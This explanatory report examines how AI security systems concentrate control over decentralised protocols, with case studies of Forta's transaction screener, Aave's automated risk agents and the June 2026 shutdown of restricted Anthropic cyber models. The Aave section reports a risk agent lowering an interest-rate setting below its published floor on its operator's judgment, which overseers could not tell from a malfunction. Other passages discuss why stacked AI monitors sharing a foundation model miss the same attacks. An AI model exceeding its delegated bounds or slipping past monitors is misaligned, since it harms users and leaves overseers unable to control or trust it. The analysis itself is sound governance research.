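# How reliance on AI security systems can put control of protocols in a few hands

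## How security decisions come to rest with a few operators

A protocol is a set of shared rules that lets independent parties run one system together. With email, for example, anyone can set up a mail server and exchange messages with servers that strangers run. Ethereum, another protocol, is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone can use it to run programs that hold, trade or lend money. Nobody needs permission to join either system, and no single party can shut either one down.

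Both need defending, though, and that means making security decisions, which are choices to allow, block, price, pause, patch or certify something to prevent harm. For example, a mail server refuses a message, or a lending program accepts a price for collateral. People once wrote the rules for most of these decisions by hand. Increasingly, a trained model makes the decisions instead, and few of the people who depend on the result could build, inspect or replace such a model. The worry is that a system nobody controls will come under the control of whoever runs its defences.

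### One transaction, five layers

An automated security decision depends on an AI security stack, whose layers are the data, the model, the vendor's product, the operator and the permission to act. A vendor is a firm that supplies a model or a security product. An operator is whoever runs the system and can put its decisions into effect.

Forta Firewall, a product that screens transactions on rollups, has all five. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions in bulk for a larger one, usually Ethereum. Its sequencer is the program that puts incoming transactions in order. *Sequencer Level Security* (2024), an early proposal for quarantining malicious transactions at the sequencer, notes that many rollups run theirs centrally.

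Suppose a user sends a transaction to a lending program on such a rollup. The data layer is already in place, since Forta (2025) trained its model, FORTRESS, on years of blockchain activity. The model gives the transaction a risk score in under 50 milliseconds. The product around it adds rules. According to Forta's documentation, each chain chooses which transactions skip the in-depth check and which checks the rest must pass, including sanctions lists and custom blocklists. The operator might be Conduit, which hosts rollups for others. According to Forta, Conduit adds a hook at the rollup's public entry point that sends each transaction's details to the Firewall before the sequencer receives the transaction. At the last layer, permission, a transaction whose score is too high is kept out of the block.

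Forta reports that the model catches more than 99% of exploits and wrongly flags one transaction in 100,000. If that false-positive rate is accurate, then on a hypothetical chain with a million transactions a day and one exploit a month, the Firewall would block about ten legitimate transactions a day, or some 300 for every attack it stopped. That trade-off may well be acceptable, but someone has to set the threshold for blocking transactions and handle complaints from users whose transactions were wrongly blocked.

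On Arbitrum rollups, a user who distrusts the sequencer can submit a transaction through Ethereum itself. Forta sells an option that closes this route to unscreened transactions, which brings the Firewall's refusal much closer to final. The same power to refuse transactions has other uses, and Forta lists among them sanctions screening and "walled-garden" chains, which are open only to approved users. *Centralized Sequencer Security vs. On-Chain Trust Networks*, a critical post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that compliance is a large part of the motive for products of this type. In a testimonial on Forta's site, a co-founder of the blockchain Plume praises the Firewall for making the chain fully compliant at the sequencer while its transactions stay permissionless, though it is hard to see how both can be true for a person whose address is on a sanctions list.

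### Four conditions that people confuse

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of control | A few parties can decide, change or withhold security decisions for many others | One vendor's blocklist applies on forty rollups, and works perfectly |
| Single point of failure | One component's failure stops or corrupts the whole system | A rollup's only entry point runs through one screening server |
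| Correlated failure | Separate systems fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce | Two rival scanners learned from the same past attacks and miss the same new one |
| Lock-in | Dependence on a supplier persists because leaving is costly, slow or risky | A chain dislikes its vendor but has no staff who could connect another |

Engineers can protect a system against a single point of failure without changing who controls it. Nottingham stresses this distinction in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 document for people who design internet protocols. Spreading a function over many machines protects it from a cut cable or a dead server, but it doesn't remove a gatekeeper. For example, a vendor with servers on three continents still has one blocklist. Nottingham also observes that large cloud and mobile operators, despite their spare equipment,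 tend to rely on a single codebase and a single control plane (the system that sends instructions to all the others), so a bad change can still reach everything.

A rollup also needs a setting for what happens when its screening service stops answering, and neither option is safe in general. If the rollup fails open, it lets every transaction through unchecked until the service returns, which would help an attacker who had caused the outage. If it fails closed, it blocks every transaction, including those of borrowers trying to repay a loan before they lose their collateral.

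### Why complexity concentrates

Security decisions can come to rest with a few operators without anyone planning it, and the process starts with the scarcity of data and skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research for governments, lists the costs of computing power, expertise and large proprietary datasets as barriers that keep smaller firms out of advanced AI. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), estimates that development costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) adds competition for talent to these barriers.

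A transaction screener presumably costs far less than that. The scarcer resources are more likely to be records of real attacks and people who understand them. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Forta (2025) sensibly keeps its model's logic private so that attackers cannot reverse-engineer it, but this also prevents customers and outside researchers from inspecting it.

Economies of scale also favor a few large suppliers. Training a model is expensive but each further query is cheap, so the cost per customer falls as more customers join. Their traffic can supply more training data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Selling through companies that host rollups for others also concentrates the market. Forta offers the Firewall through four of these companies, Gelato, Conduit, Quicknode and Zeeve, and the rollup Ink adopted it through Gelato without writing custom code. Many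 chains can end up with the same supplier even though each made its own sensible choice.

The need for speed is what moves authority furthest from ordinary participants. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 exploits and other failures from 2016 to 2026 and looked closely at 52 cases in which somebody intervened. A small set of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident. Delegated councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days to weeks. Elem and Talmon also give a formula for choosing among such arrangements:

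expected cost = standing cost of central power + Σ probability of incident × (time to contain × damage rate + disruption from intervening)

The sum covers the kinds of incident a protocol might face. Suppose an attack drains $1 million a minute and has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that keyholders need 30 minutes to stop it while a council needs 75. If both cause the same disruption, relying on the keyholders saves $45 million in an attack, or an expected $4.5 million a year. The community should prefer the council only if it would pay more than $4.5 million a year to avoid the extra centralisation. If the attack drained money twice as fast, that threshold would double. Some attacks finish within a single block of transactions, too fast for the keyholders to respond, so only an automated check already in place can help.

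The record supports speed less than the formula does, and it does not show that the fastest party gets the best result. In the 52 cases, containment success was 38% for keyholders, 54% for councils and 88% for votes. This ranking is weak evidence, because there were only nine council cases and five votes, and the votes were mostly about recovering money after the damage.

A model that acts in milliseconds cannot wait for human approval, so its customers must authorize it in advance, and they then have reasons never to revoke that authority. For example, the designers of Balancer, a trading protocol, set an expiry date on the power to pause each pool of funds, so that the pools would eventually be beyond anyone's control. When an attacker struck in November 2025, nobody could pause the pools whose date had passed, and the exploit succeeded there. The team paused newer pools in time, after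 the monitoring company Hypernative detected the attack. That outcome gives other protocols a reason to leave the power in place. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found working functions for freezing funds in 16 of them, and another 19 that could add one with minor changes.

The ability to check or replace the system in-house is the last to go. Once a product works, the people who could have examined it move on to other work. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the international report, mentions early findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a system's results without enough scrutiny.

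Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has made a similar complaint about protocols themselves. In *Simplifying the L1* (2025), he argued that simplicity lowers the risk of domination by a "technocratic class". In January 2026, posting as vitalik.eth, he wrote that users of an overcomplicated protocol must trust "a small class of high priests" to tell them what it does. He also proposed a "walkaway test" of whether new teams could take over if the existing ones left. Buterin was writing about code and cryptography, which a determined outsider can at least read. The problem is harder with a proprietary AI model, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

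Nottingham points out, however, that complicated and risky functions, such as card payments, often end up with a few specialists because specialists give them proper attention, and that a large operator may keep a service running better than many small ones. Forty small chains that each built their own screener would probably lose more money to thieves than if they relied on a few specialists. He suggests asking how hard it is to switch providers or to use several at once. Both are probably quite hard when the screener sits at a rollup's only entry point and nobody on the staff understands it.

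### Counting vendors and counting models

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten suppliers with equal shares score 0.10. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

If four security vendors hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, equivalent to about 3.3 equal vendors. If the first three build their products on the same AI model, the shares at the model layer are 90 and 10%, and the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, equivalent to about 1.2 equal suppliers. Customers still compare four brands, but a flaw in the shared model would reach 90% of them, while a flaw in any one vendor's own software would reach at most 40%.

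An individual customer cannot easily notice this. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on AI in British finance, describes how concentration turns individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability that no single firm can fully observe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for access to language models in late 2025. Even if those three were equal in size, the index would be at least 0.26, which is equivalent to a market with fewer than four equal suppliers. The estimate covers business use in general, though, and does not include purpose-built models such as Forta's.

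Bengio and colleagues say that relying on a few models creates single points of failure. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Models from separate developers may also share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways, though the extent to which their errors coincide would have to be measured. Models are difficult to repair after deployment because repairs disrupt the applications running on them.

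The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) named cybersecurity and defence among the sectors where flaws in dominant models could cause simultaneous failures. The series gives a plausible account of how such failures could arise, but the 2025 edition reported that there were no established methods for modelling their impact, and the 2026 edition does not estimate it either.

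Bengio and colleagues also discuss defence in depth, the practice of layering independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, and they caution that it may do less against systemic risks. The benefit of layering depends largely on the safeguards being independent. Two scanners that run on the same model are closer to one safeguard than two, because they are likely to miss the same attacks.

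### From outage to catastrophe

Most failures of a security service are outages, in which transactions stop until engineers restart something. A failure becomes a catastrophe only if the same model is acting in many systems at once, has permission to act without being asked, and makes errors that do irreversible harm before anyone with the authority to override it can do so.

The error could be an ordinary fault, a compromise or misuse, though the examples here are all hypothetical. An update could make the model score loan repayments as attacks, so that borrowers on dozens of chains lose their collateral in the same hour. An intruder at the vendor could arrange for his own transactions to pass, which would leave every chain open without raising an alarm. The vendor, or a government with leverage over it, could add names to the blocklist that have nothing to do with theft, and the software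 would still be working as designed.

Adding a second model to monitor the first may not be a reliable safeguard, according to a mathematical argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Monitors built on the same foundation model (a large general model that many products share) have a blind spot in common, so adding more of them averages out their separate errors but doesn't reduce the common one. The paper also finds that defensive AI used for detection and response reduces ordinary, reversible losses but not irreversible ones. It "manages the body and feeds the tail", where the tail is the irreversible losses, which only prevention can reduce. This is a problem for protocols because prevention often means screening transactions before they execute, which gives a model standing permission to block them.

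Much therefore depends on who controls the emergency override. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of organisations that run protocols by collective vote, explains that a delay before an action takes effect gives people time to detect a danger, but an emergency mechanism determines whether any of them has the authority to stop it. A community might spot a fault within a minute but be unable to intervene because only the vendor of the failing system holds the override key.

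The override can be limited to a narrow power to pause, which the same study separates from an unrestricted power to rewrite the code. Elem and Talmon found that interventions limited to one account or one feature contained incidents at least as successfully as interventions across a whole protocol or chain, and were slightly faster at the median. A protocol that keeps its own power to disconnect the screener, and has someone available who knows how to use it, can reduce a mass blocking to an outage. The protocol will be unscreened while the screener is disconnected, and the power doesn't help against a compromise that nobody has noticed.

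### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can yet say from experience how likely any of this is. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that crypto and AI are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration" and that tools for detecting fraudulent or buggy programs work best in controlled settings with ample training data. There is little direct evidence on AI security stacks in protocols, and a fair amount of it comes from companies that sell them.

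The better evidence comes from related systems, where parts of this process have already been tested in practice. Aave, a lending protocol, is the closest case, because it let automated agents adjust its risk settings and then lost the firm that operated them. The shutdown of June 2026 is evidence about frontier AI models themselves and who can withdraw them. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which protect websites and computers, each had a fault that spread widely enough for outsiders to trace it, though neither fault was in a frontier model. Crashed computers can also be restarted, whereas blockchain payments generally can't be reversed. Email is an open protocol with decades of automated filtering. Ethereum's suppliers of blocks and node software are mostly not AI systems, but their market shares are public, so anyone can measure how concentrated they are.

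## Aave's automated risk agents and the departure of their operator

Aave is a lending protocol that runs on Ethereum and more than a dozen other blockchains. Anyone can deposit tokens to earn interest and can borrow against those deposits. Holders of the AAVE token vote on the protocol's rules and together form the Aave DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation). The DAO has no staff, so it hires outside firms. One of them, Chaos Labs, managed Aave's risk from November 2022 and gradually passed much of the work to its own software. In March 2026 an error in that software cost the owners of 34 accounts about $1 million. Four weeks later Chaos Labs resigned, and Aave had to find out how much of its risk management it could run without the firm.

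### How a price can close a loan

Aave has no way of checking a borrower's credit, so every loan needs collateral worth more than the debt. For each kind of collateral the voters set a liquidation threshold, the share of its value that counts as cover. The health factor measures how close a loan is to the limit:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

Once the health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying the debt and taking collateral of equal value from the borrower, plus a small bonus. The bonus attracts bots that compete to do this within seconds, which protects lenders when prices fall.

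Suppose a borrower has collateral worth 100, a debt of 93 and a liquidation threshold of 95%. The health factor is 100 × 0.95 ÷ 93, or about 1.02, and the loan is safe. If the reported price of the collateral drops by 2.85%, the health factor becomes 97.15 × 0.95 ÷ 93, or about 0.99, and a bot can close the loan.

That margin would be reckless for most assets, but the borrowers in this case held wstETH, a token that represents staked ether (ether locked up to help run Ethereum) plus the rewards it has earned. Its value in ether climbs slowly and rarely drops, so Aave has a setting called E-Mode that allows high thresholds for people who borrow ether against it. Some borrowers use the ether to buy more wstETH, deposit that and borrow again.

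A program on a blockchain can't look up a price itself, so it relies on a price oracle, a service that publishes prices where the program can read them. ConsenSys Diligence's *Aave Protocol V2* (2020), an early audit, states, "If the oracle gets malicious, funds can be stolen." An accidental error in the oracle can also cause a borrower to lose collateral.

### What the voters delegated

Aave has hundreds of settings, and a vote on each change would take days. So the DAO created Risk Stewards, programs that let named parties adjust certain settings within limits and without a vote. Chaos Labs could use them by hand or connect its own off-chain engine, software that runs outside the blockchain and is visible only to the firm.

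In November 2025 voters approved a more general version of the automated route, by about 687,000 AAVE tokens to none. Chaos Labs had designed it with BGD Labs, which did much of Aave's engineering. According to Aave DAO's *Chaos Risk Agents*, the engine first publishes a recommended value on the blockchain. A program called the Agent Hub then checks general conditions, such as the minimum delay since the last change. Finally, an agent, a small program with permission over one type of setting, applies its own tests and writes the new value into Aave. The DAO owns these programs and can withdraw their permissions.

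Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) limited the engine to changes of 30% at a time in the caps on how much of a token people may supply or borrow, while people using the manual route could change them by up to 100%. The DAO thus owned the last layer of the stack, the permission to act, while Chaos Labs supplied and operated the model and the product.

Nothing published about these agents shows that they were language models. Chaos Labs has referred in general terms to machine-learning models it built for Aave, but the two agents that drew criticism in early 2026 used published formulas simple enough to calculate by hand. The case is therefore better evidence about depending on closed software and the firm that runs it than about errors specific to frontier AI.

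### The first update

One agent controlled a safety device called CAPO, the Correlated Asset Price Oracle. An attacker who could make wstETH look more valuable than it is could borrow against the imaginary part and never repay. CAPO prevents this by capping the exchange rate between wstETH and stETH, the plain staked token behind it. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), written on the day of the incident by the DAO's second risk firm, gives the formula:

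highest allowed rate = snapshot rate + growth allowance per second × seconds since the snapshot

If the live rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap. The snapshot consists of a rate and a date, and the formula makes sense only if the rate is from that date.

The agent's permission to run CAPO took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026, and the agent made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the engine had calculated a snapshot rate of 1.2282, the true rate of a week earlier. Reaching it required raising the stored rate of 1.1572 by about 6.1%, but the contract allowed at most 3% every three days, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The snapshot date had no equivalent limit and moved to seven days before the update. The formula then added one week's growth to 1.1919, giving a cap of about 1.1939, while the live rate was close to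 1.23.

The stored rate was more than a year old, but this caused no trouble because the formula added a long period of growth to it. The update raised the rate by 3% but also changed its date, which removed nearly all of that growth. If the engine had changed only the rate, the cap would have risen unnoticed.

Instead, Aave's price for wstETH fell in one step from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, about 2.85% too low, while the price of ether stayed the same. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the change went from the engine to the blockchain in a single block with no human review. Over the next two minutes, liquidators carried out 47 liquidations, 20 in Aave's main Ethereum market, Core, and 27 in a second market, Prime. According to LlamaRisk, every borrower they liquidated had been above the limit one block earlier.

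LlamaRisk noticed the unusual liquidations within minutes. By 13:13 UTC Chaos Labs had paused all its automated updates, and by 14:11 it had found the cause. The stewards cut the borrowing cap for wstETH to one token in both markets, because anyone could otherwise have borrowed it against too little collateral. At 15:53 Chaos Labs and BGD Labs used their manual keys to correct the price, which had been wrong for four hours and eight minutes. All the liquidations had happened in the first two minutes, too fast for any keyholder to step in.

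### What the borrowers lost

The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that 34 accounts had lost a combined $26 million. That was roughly the size of the loans that liquidators closed, and the borrowers didn't lose most of it, because liquidation cleared their debts as well as taking their collateral. Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk each published a narrower figure, as did TokenLogic, a firm that works on the DAO's treasury, in its proposal *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026).

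| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid | LlamaRisk |
| $27.6 million | Collateral that they took | LlamaRisk |
| $1.03 million | Borrowers' loss | LlamaRisk |
| 499 ETH | Liquidators' gain | Chaos Labs |
| 512 ETH | Borrowers' loss | TokenLogic |

The two figures in ether differ by 13 ETH because Aave takes a share of each liquidation bonus, which the borrowers lost but the liquidators never received. LlamaRisk's $1.03 million comes to about 498 ETH at that morning's price, which seems to be close to Chaos Labs' figure only by coincidence. LlamaRisk counted Aave's share but apparently valued the excess collateral at the false, lower price. At the true price, its total would be within a few ETH of TokenLogic's.

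In the illustrative loan, a liquidator who repays the whole debt of 93 receives collateral worth 93.93 at the oracle's price, including the 1% bonus that applied to these loans. At the true price, that collateral is worth about 96.7. The borrower's collateral was originally worth 7 more than the debt, but the borrower is left with only 3.3. About three quarters of the borrower's loss comes from the false price and the rest from the bonus.

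TokenLogic proposed that the DAO refund the borrowers in full and recover what it could. The largest recovery, about 141.6 ETH, came from Chainlink, a network that supplies prices and runs automated jobs for blockchains. The faulty update was publicly visible before it ran, and a trader paid to place liquidations directly behind it. By default, most of such a payment goes to whoever sent the triggering transaction, in this case the Chainlink node that delivered the update. Chainlink agreed to hand the money over. Aave's own fees contributed 13.3 ETH, and BGD Labs persuaded another trader to return 41.6 ETH. The DAO's net cost was 316.94 ETH, about $650,000 at the price on 10 March.

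The proposal required nothing from Chaos Labs. One forum member supported the refund but called the arrangement a moral hazard, since contractors have little financial reason to test thoroughly if the treasury pays for their mistakes. In its post-mortem, Chaos Labs stressed that Aave had incurred no bad debt. That was true, but bad debt measures lenders' losses from unpaid loans, and this error hurt borrowers.

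### The dispute over oversight

Chaos Labs at first described the cause as a misalignment on the blockchain and denied that its engine or CAPO had a design flaw. LlamaRisk, replying to the *Post-Mortem*, blamed the engine. The contract's 3% limit was fixed and public, and the engine's job was to produce updates that worked within it. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the problem, as would a one-line check that the new cap was above the live rate.

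Replying to the *Post-Mortem* discussion, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility because it had operated the system that produced the update. It also defended its record, saying that its tools had safely made thousands of changes to Aave over more than three years and that CAPO had worked for about two years without distorting a price. It called the failure a narrow edge case. The true rate of wstETH moves by less than 0.1% a week, so a 6.1% jump was possible only because nobody had updated the snapshot for over a year.

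The track record matters, and a human team changing as many settings would surely have made mistakes too. The edge-case defence is weaker, because the old value was public and the agent processed it on its first update, so a test with real data would have found the problem at once. Chaos Labs also promised a new check that would reject any cap below the live rate plus a margin, which is close to what LlamaRisk had said was missing.

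The on-chain limits had worked as written but still let the error through, because they restricted how far one number could move, while the harm came from the combination of two. LlamaRisk proposed that before approving any agent, the DAO should work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allowed. This seems the most useful idea to come out of the incident, partly because it doesn't require seeing the vendor's code.

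Forum members suggested automatically pausing liquidations after an abnormal drop. Chaos Labs objected that CAPO must sometimes hold the price below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. A mechanism that couldn't distinguish this from an abnormal drop would weaken the defence against theft.

LlamaRisk also complained that it could see what reached the blockchain but couldn't audit the code that produced it. It had no right to co-sign changes or review them beforehand. LlamaRisk was a competitor asking for more authority, and it later took over the whole job, so its account deserves some caution. But Chaos Labs did not dispute that the code was closed, and an earlier episode shows why that mattered.

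The earlier agent set interest rates. When borrowers have taken nearly all the deposits of a token, depositors can't withdraw. Aave therefore charges borrowers a steeper rate, governed by a setting called slope2, once utilisation (the share of deposits out on loan) passes a set level. Slope2 for ether had been fixed at 20%. Under Chaos Labs' agent, it started at 8% and was supposed to rise as a shortage continued.

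LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) examined two shortages in February 2026. In the first, utilisation passed the 92% trigger and kept climbing, and six hours later the agent cut slope2 to 6.5%. In the second, utilisation reached 99.85% while slope2 stood at 6.73%, so the maximum borrowing rate was 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the old fixed setting. For 125 hours in a row, slope2 stayed below 8%, which LlamaRisk understood to be its published floor.

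Chaos Labs replied that 8% was a starting point and not a floor. It had lowered slope2 because returns on staked ether were falling and a sudden rise in borrowing costs might have pushed many leveraged borrowers to unwind at once. Depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ETH during the period, and the market adjusted without losses to lenders.

This argument is plausible as a point about interest rates, but it is a poor defence of the delegation, because the proposal that voters approved said the bounds would be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". If Chaos Labs could lower slope2 whenever it judged that conditions called for it, the firm was setting the rate and the formula was only one of its tools. Outsiders could not tell a malfunction from a decision until the firm explained which it was.

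### Why Chaos Labs left

Chaos Labs announced on 6 April 2026 that it was leaving Aave. BGD Labs had left five days earlier, and the Aave Chan Initiative (ACI), which worked on governance and growth, had said in March that it was winding down. Chaos Labs gave three reasons for leaving. The other departures had increased its workload and the risk of mistakes. A new version of the protocol, V4, had a different architecture, so the firm would have to rebuild its tools while still running the old version, V3. The firm had also lost money on Aave for three years.

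Chaos Labs said banks spend 6 to 10% of revenue on compliance and risk, while Aave had earned $142 million in 2025 and paid the firm $3 million, or about 2%. It said it needed at least $8 million to cover both versions of the protocol. Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, supported $5 million. Chaos Labs also pointed out that no law settles what a risk manager owes when a protocol fails, so its potential liability had no clear limit. It said the two sides would still disagree about how to manage risk even with more money.

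Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, gave a different account in his reply to *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*. He said Chaos Labs had asked to become the protocol's sole risk provider. It had also wanted its vaults (pooled investment products) to be the exclusive default in Aave's deals with businesses, and its price oracles to have a larger role in new deployments. Aave Labs refused because it thought two risk providers made the protocol more resilient. *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*, by yyctrader, quotes Kulechov as also insisting on vaults free of "vendor lock-in" and reports his claim that Chaos Labs had already begun winding down its work for other protocols.

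Chaos Labs' statement doesn't mention these requests. It also omits the March error, as an angry forum member pointed out. Both accounts can be true, since a firm losing money on a contract might well ask for a higher fee and exclusivity. If Kulechov is right, Aave avoided a serious concentration of control by refusing, because one closed system would have had no rival and a larger role in setting prices. But the exits also removed firms that could stand up to Aave Labs. Tiger Research attributed the departures to six months of conflict in which Aave Labs was believed to hold the real power behind the DAO's votes.

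### What Aave could replace

The handover was orderly. Chaos Labs proposed to finish within 30 days and to turn off its agents for caps, interest rates and one class of collateral, leaving those settings under manual control. It said the transition could be short because, unlike in the other recent departures, Aave already had a second provider.

Aave's DAO used two risk firms on principle and had hired LlamaRisk in 2024 to fill a vacancy, at a cost of 250,000 GHO (Aave's dollar-linked token) for six months, according to Event Horizon's *Onboard Llamarisk as a Risk Provider*. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) records that the manual controls had two signers and needed both signatures. The keys passed from Chaos Labs and BGD Labs to LlamaRisk and Aave Labs on 17 networks. Chaos Labs' engine published nothing after 8 April, and LlamaRisk prepared a proposal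 to remove the engine's access.

The second provider, LlamaRisk, could take over the decisions but not the software. In its bid for a new contract, *Renew LlamaRisk as Risk Service Provider* (2026), it wrote that the operator's exit had left Aave without its automated risk infrastructure, which the protocol had never owned and could not inspect or run for itself. LlamaRisk called this lock-in. The term fits the automation, which Aave lost along with the vendor, but fits the rest of the service less well, because Aave kept lending and new people were changing its settings within days.

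Ownership mostly determined which parts of the system Aave kept when Chaos Labs left. The DAO kept the Agent Hub and the manual keys, which it owned, but lost the engine, which belonged to Chaos Labs. Aave could fall back on people because trained analysts can choose its numerical settings by hand, though more slowly. A protocol that relied on a frontier model to find attacks might have no manual alternative.

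### Who has managed the risk since

LlamaRisk now recommends most changes and Aave Labs reviews them. Voters approved a one-year contract for LlamaRisk, whose final request was for 1.5 million GHO upfront, another 1.5 million GHO spread over the year, and 5,000 AAVE. When a forum member asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed, LlamaRisk answered that the previous pair had worked under the same rule and that each signer had its own role. It didn't say how they would break a deadlock. Under a two-of-two rule, either signer can block a change, so a disputed change would presumably have to go to a full vote.

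Both former signers were outside contractors. Now one signer is the protocol's developer, which another forum member had opposed in advance, arguing that builders shouldn't judge their own risks. LlamaRisk has also become less independent. In its bid, it offered to give up its other clients within six months and to raise sensitive matters privately with Aave Labs and the other contractors before making them public. Voters had learned the details of the February episode because LlamaRisk published a critical analysis of another contractor's work. A similar analysis seems less likely now, and LlamaRisk does not share control with a rival risk firm that could write one.

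The first crisis came on 18 April, twelve days after Chaos Labs' announcement, which was too early for a fair test. The Defiant's *Aave DAO Asked to Commit 25,000 ETH to Industry-Wide rsETH Recovery Fund* reported that an attacker stole 152,577 rsETH, another staking token, from a bridge (a system that moves tokens between blockchains). The theft left rsETH, which Aave had accepted as collateral, without full backing. The contractors asked the DAO to put 25,000 ETH, nearly $58 million, towards a rescue, according to The Block's *Aave proposes 25,000 ETH contribution to DeFi United* (2026). That is almost 80 times the net cost of the March error. The fault lay in the bridge, not in any old or new risk agent, although risk settings help determine how much of a token a lending protocol will accept. LlamaRisk later proposed a stricter standard for collateral across the whole protocol.

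Routine work has continued by hand. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for August lists 13 published sets of changes to V3 and four rounds of cap increases on V4. Chaos Labs had cited hundreds of updates a month. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one published set can change many settings, but the manual process is almost certainly slower. It also produces a written proposal for each set, which outsiders can read. TokenLogic also made such a proposal that month, recommending a cut in ether borrowing rates.

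LlamaRisk has built a replacement, under different ownership, for one of the discontinued agents, which priced and set loan terms for Pendle principal tokens. These tokens pay out a fixed amount at a future date. By August, LlamaRisk had deployed the system on Ethereum, ready for a vote to activate it. Under LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*, the DAO owns every contract, and the risk manager can only propose changes. The calculations run on Chainlink's computing network, with identifiers that let outsiders verify which program ran. The Risk Agents framework is unchanged.

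This should make the next departure less disruptive, because the DAO would keep the code, but it also increases Aave's dependence on Chainlink, which already supplies most of its prices. In the debate over Chaos Labs' version of the same agent, LlamaRisk warned in its response to *Pendle Principal Token Risk Oracle* that combining risk advice with pricing could make prices less neutral. Chaos Labs had answered that Aave's 25 or more deployments needed that much automation. LlamaRisk now does both jobs itself despite its warning, though others can check its code.

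In October 2026 an outside firm, Sentora, rather than LlamaRisk, began setting the risk terms for three new V4 markets. The DAO can revoke Sentora's powers, and the governing proposal calls for a 48-hour delay before any change that increases risk. EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Opens Three Ethereum Markets With Sentora Setting Risk Terms* (2026) reports that, according to the proposal, no contractor had been assigned or paid to review submissions, and LlamaRisk had not reviewed the setup because its contract didn't cover it.

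LlamaRisk's influence is clearest in a plan from November 2026 to freeze three tokens on V3's Core market. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) describes a forum post, signed as the founder of the staking company StakeWise, asking for a separate vote on StakeWise's token. Rocket Pool asked for a separate review of its token, which secured 317 positions on Aave. So a risk firm's judgement can affect the business of companies that never hired it. These companies could at least contest the published proposal before anything changed, whereas the borrowers in March had no warning.

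## Restricted cyber models and the June 2026 shutdown

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models from the American developer Anthropic that security teams had begun using to find flaws in software. By night, Anthropic had switched both off for everybody. Customers had no warning, whereas Aave had 30 days to prepare when Chaos Labs resigned and had people who could choose the numbers by hand.

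Both are frontier models, general-purpose systems among the most capable in existence, so this case is closer to the worry about complex AI than Aave's simple formulas were. But unlike a transaction screener, the models look for weaknesses in code before an attacker finds them, and nobody seems to have been relying on them to approve a protocol's transactions.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

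Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

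Outside testing supported the claim. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute had found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before.

A model that finds software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. It chose the participants itself, though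 it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each was chosen because a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours big vendors. A lending protocol with 50,000 users would fall far short of that scale, even if a thief could empty it in one transaction.

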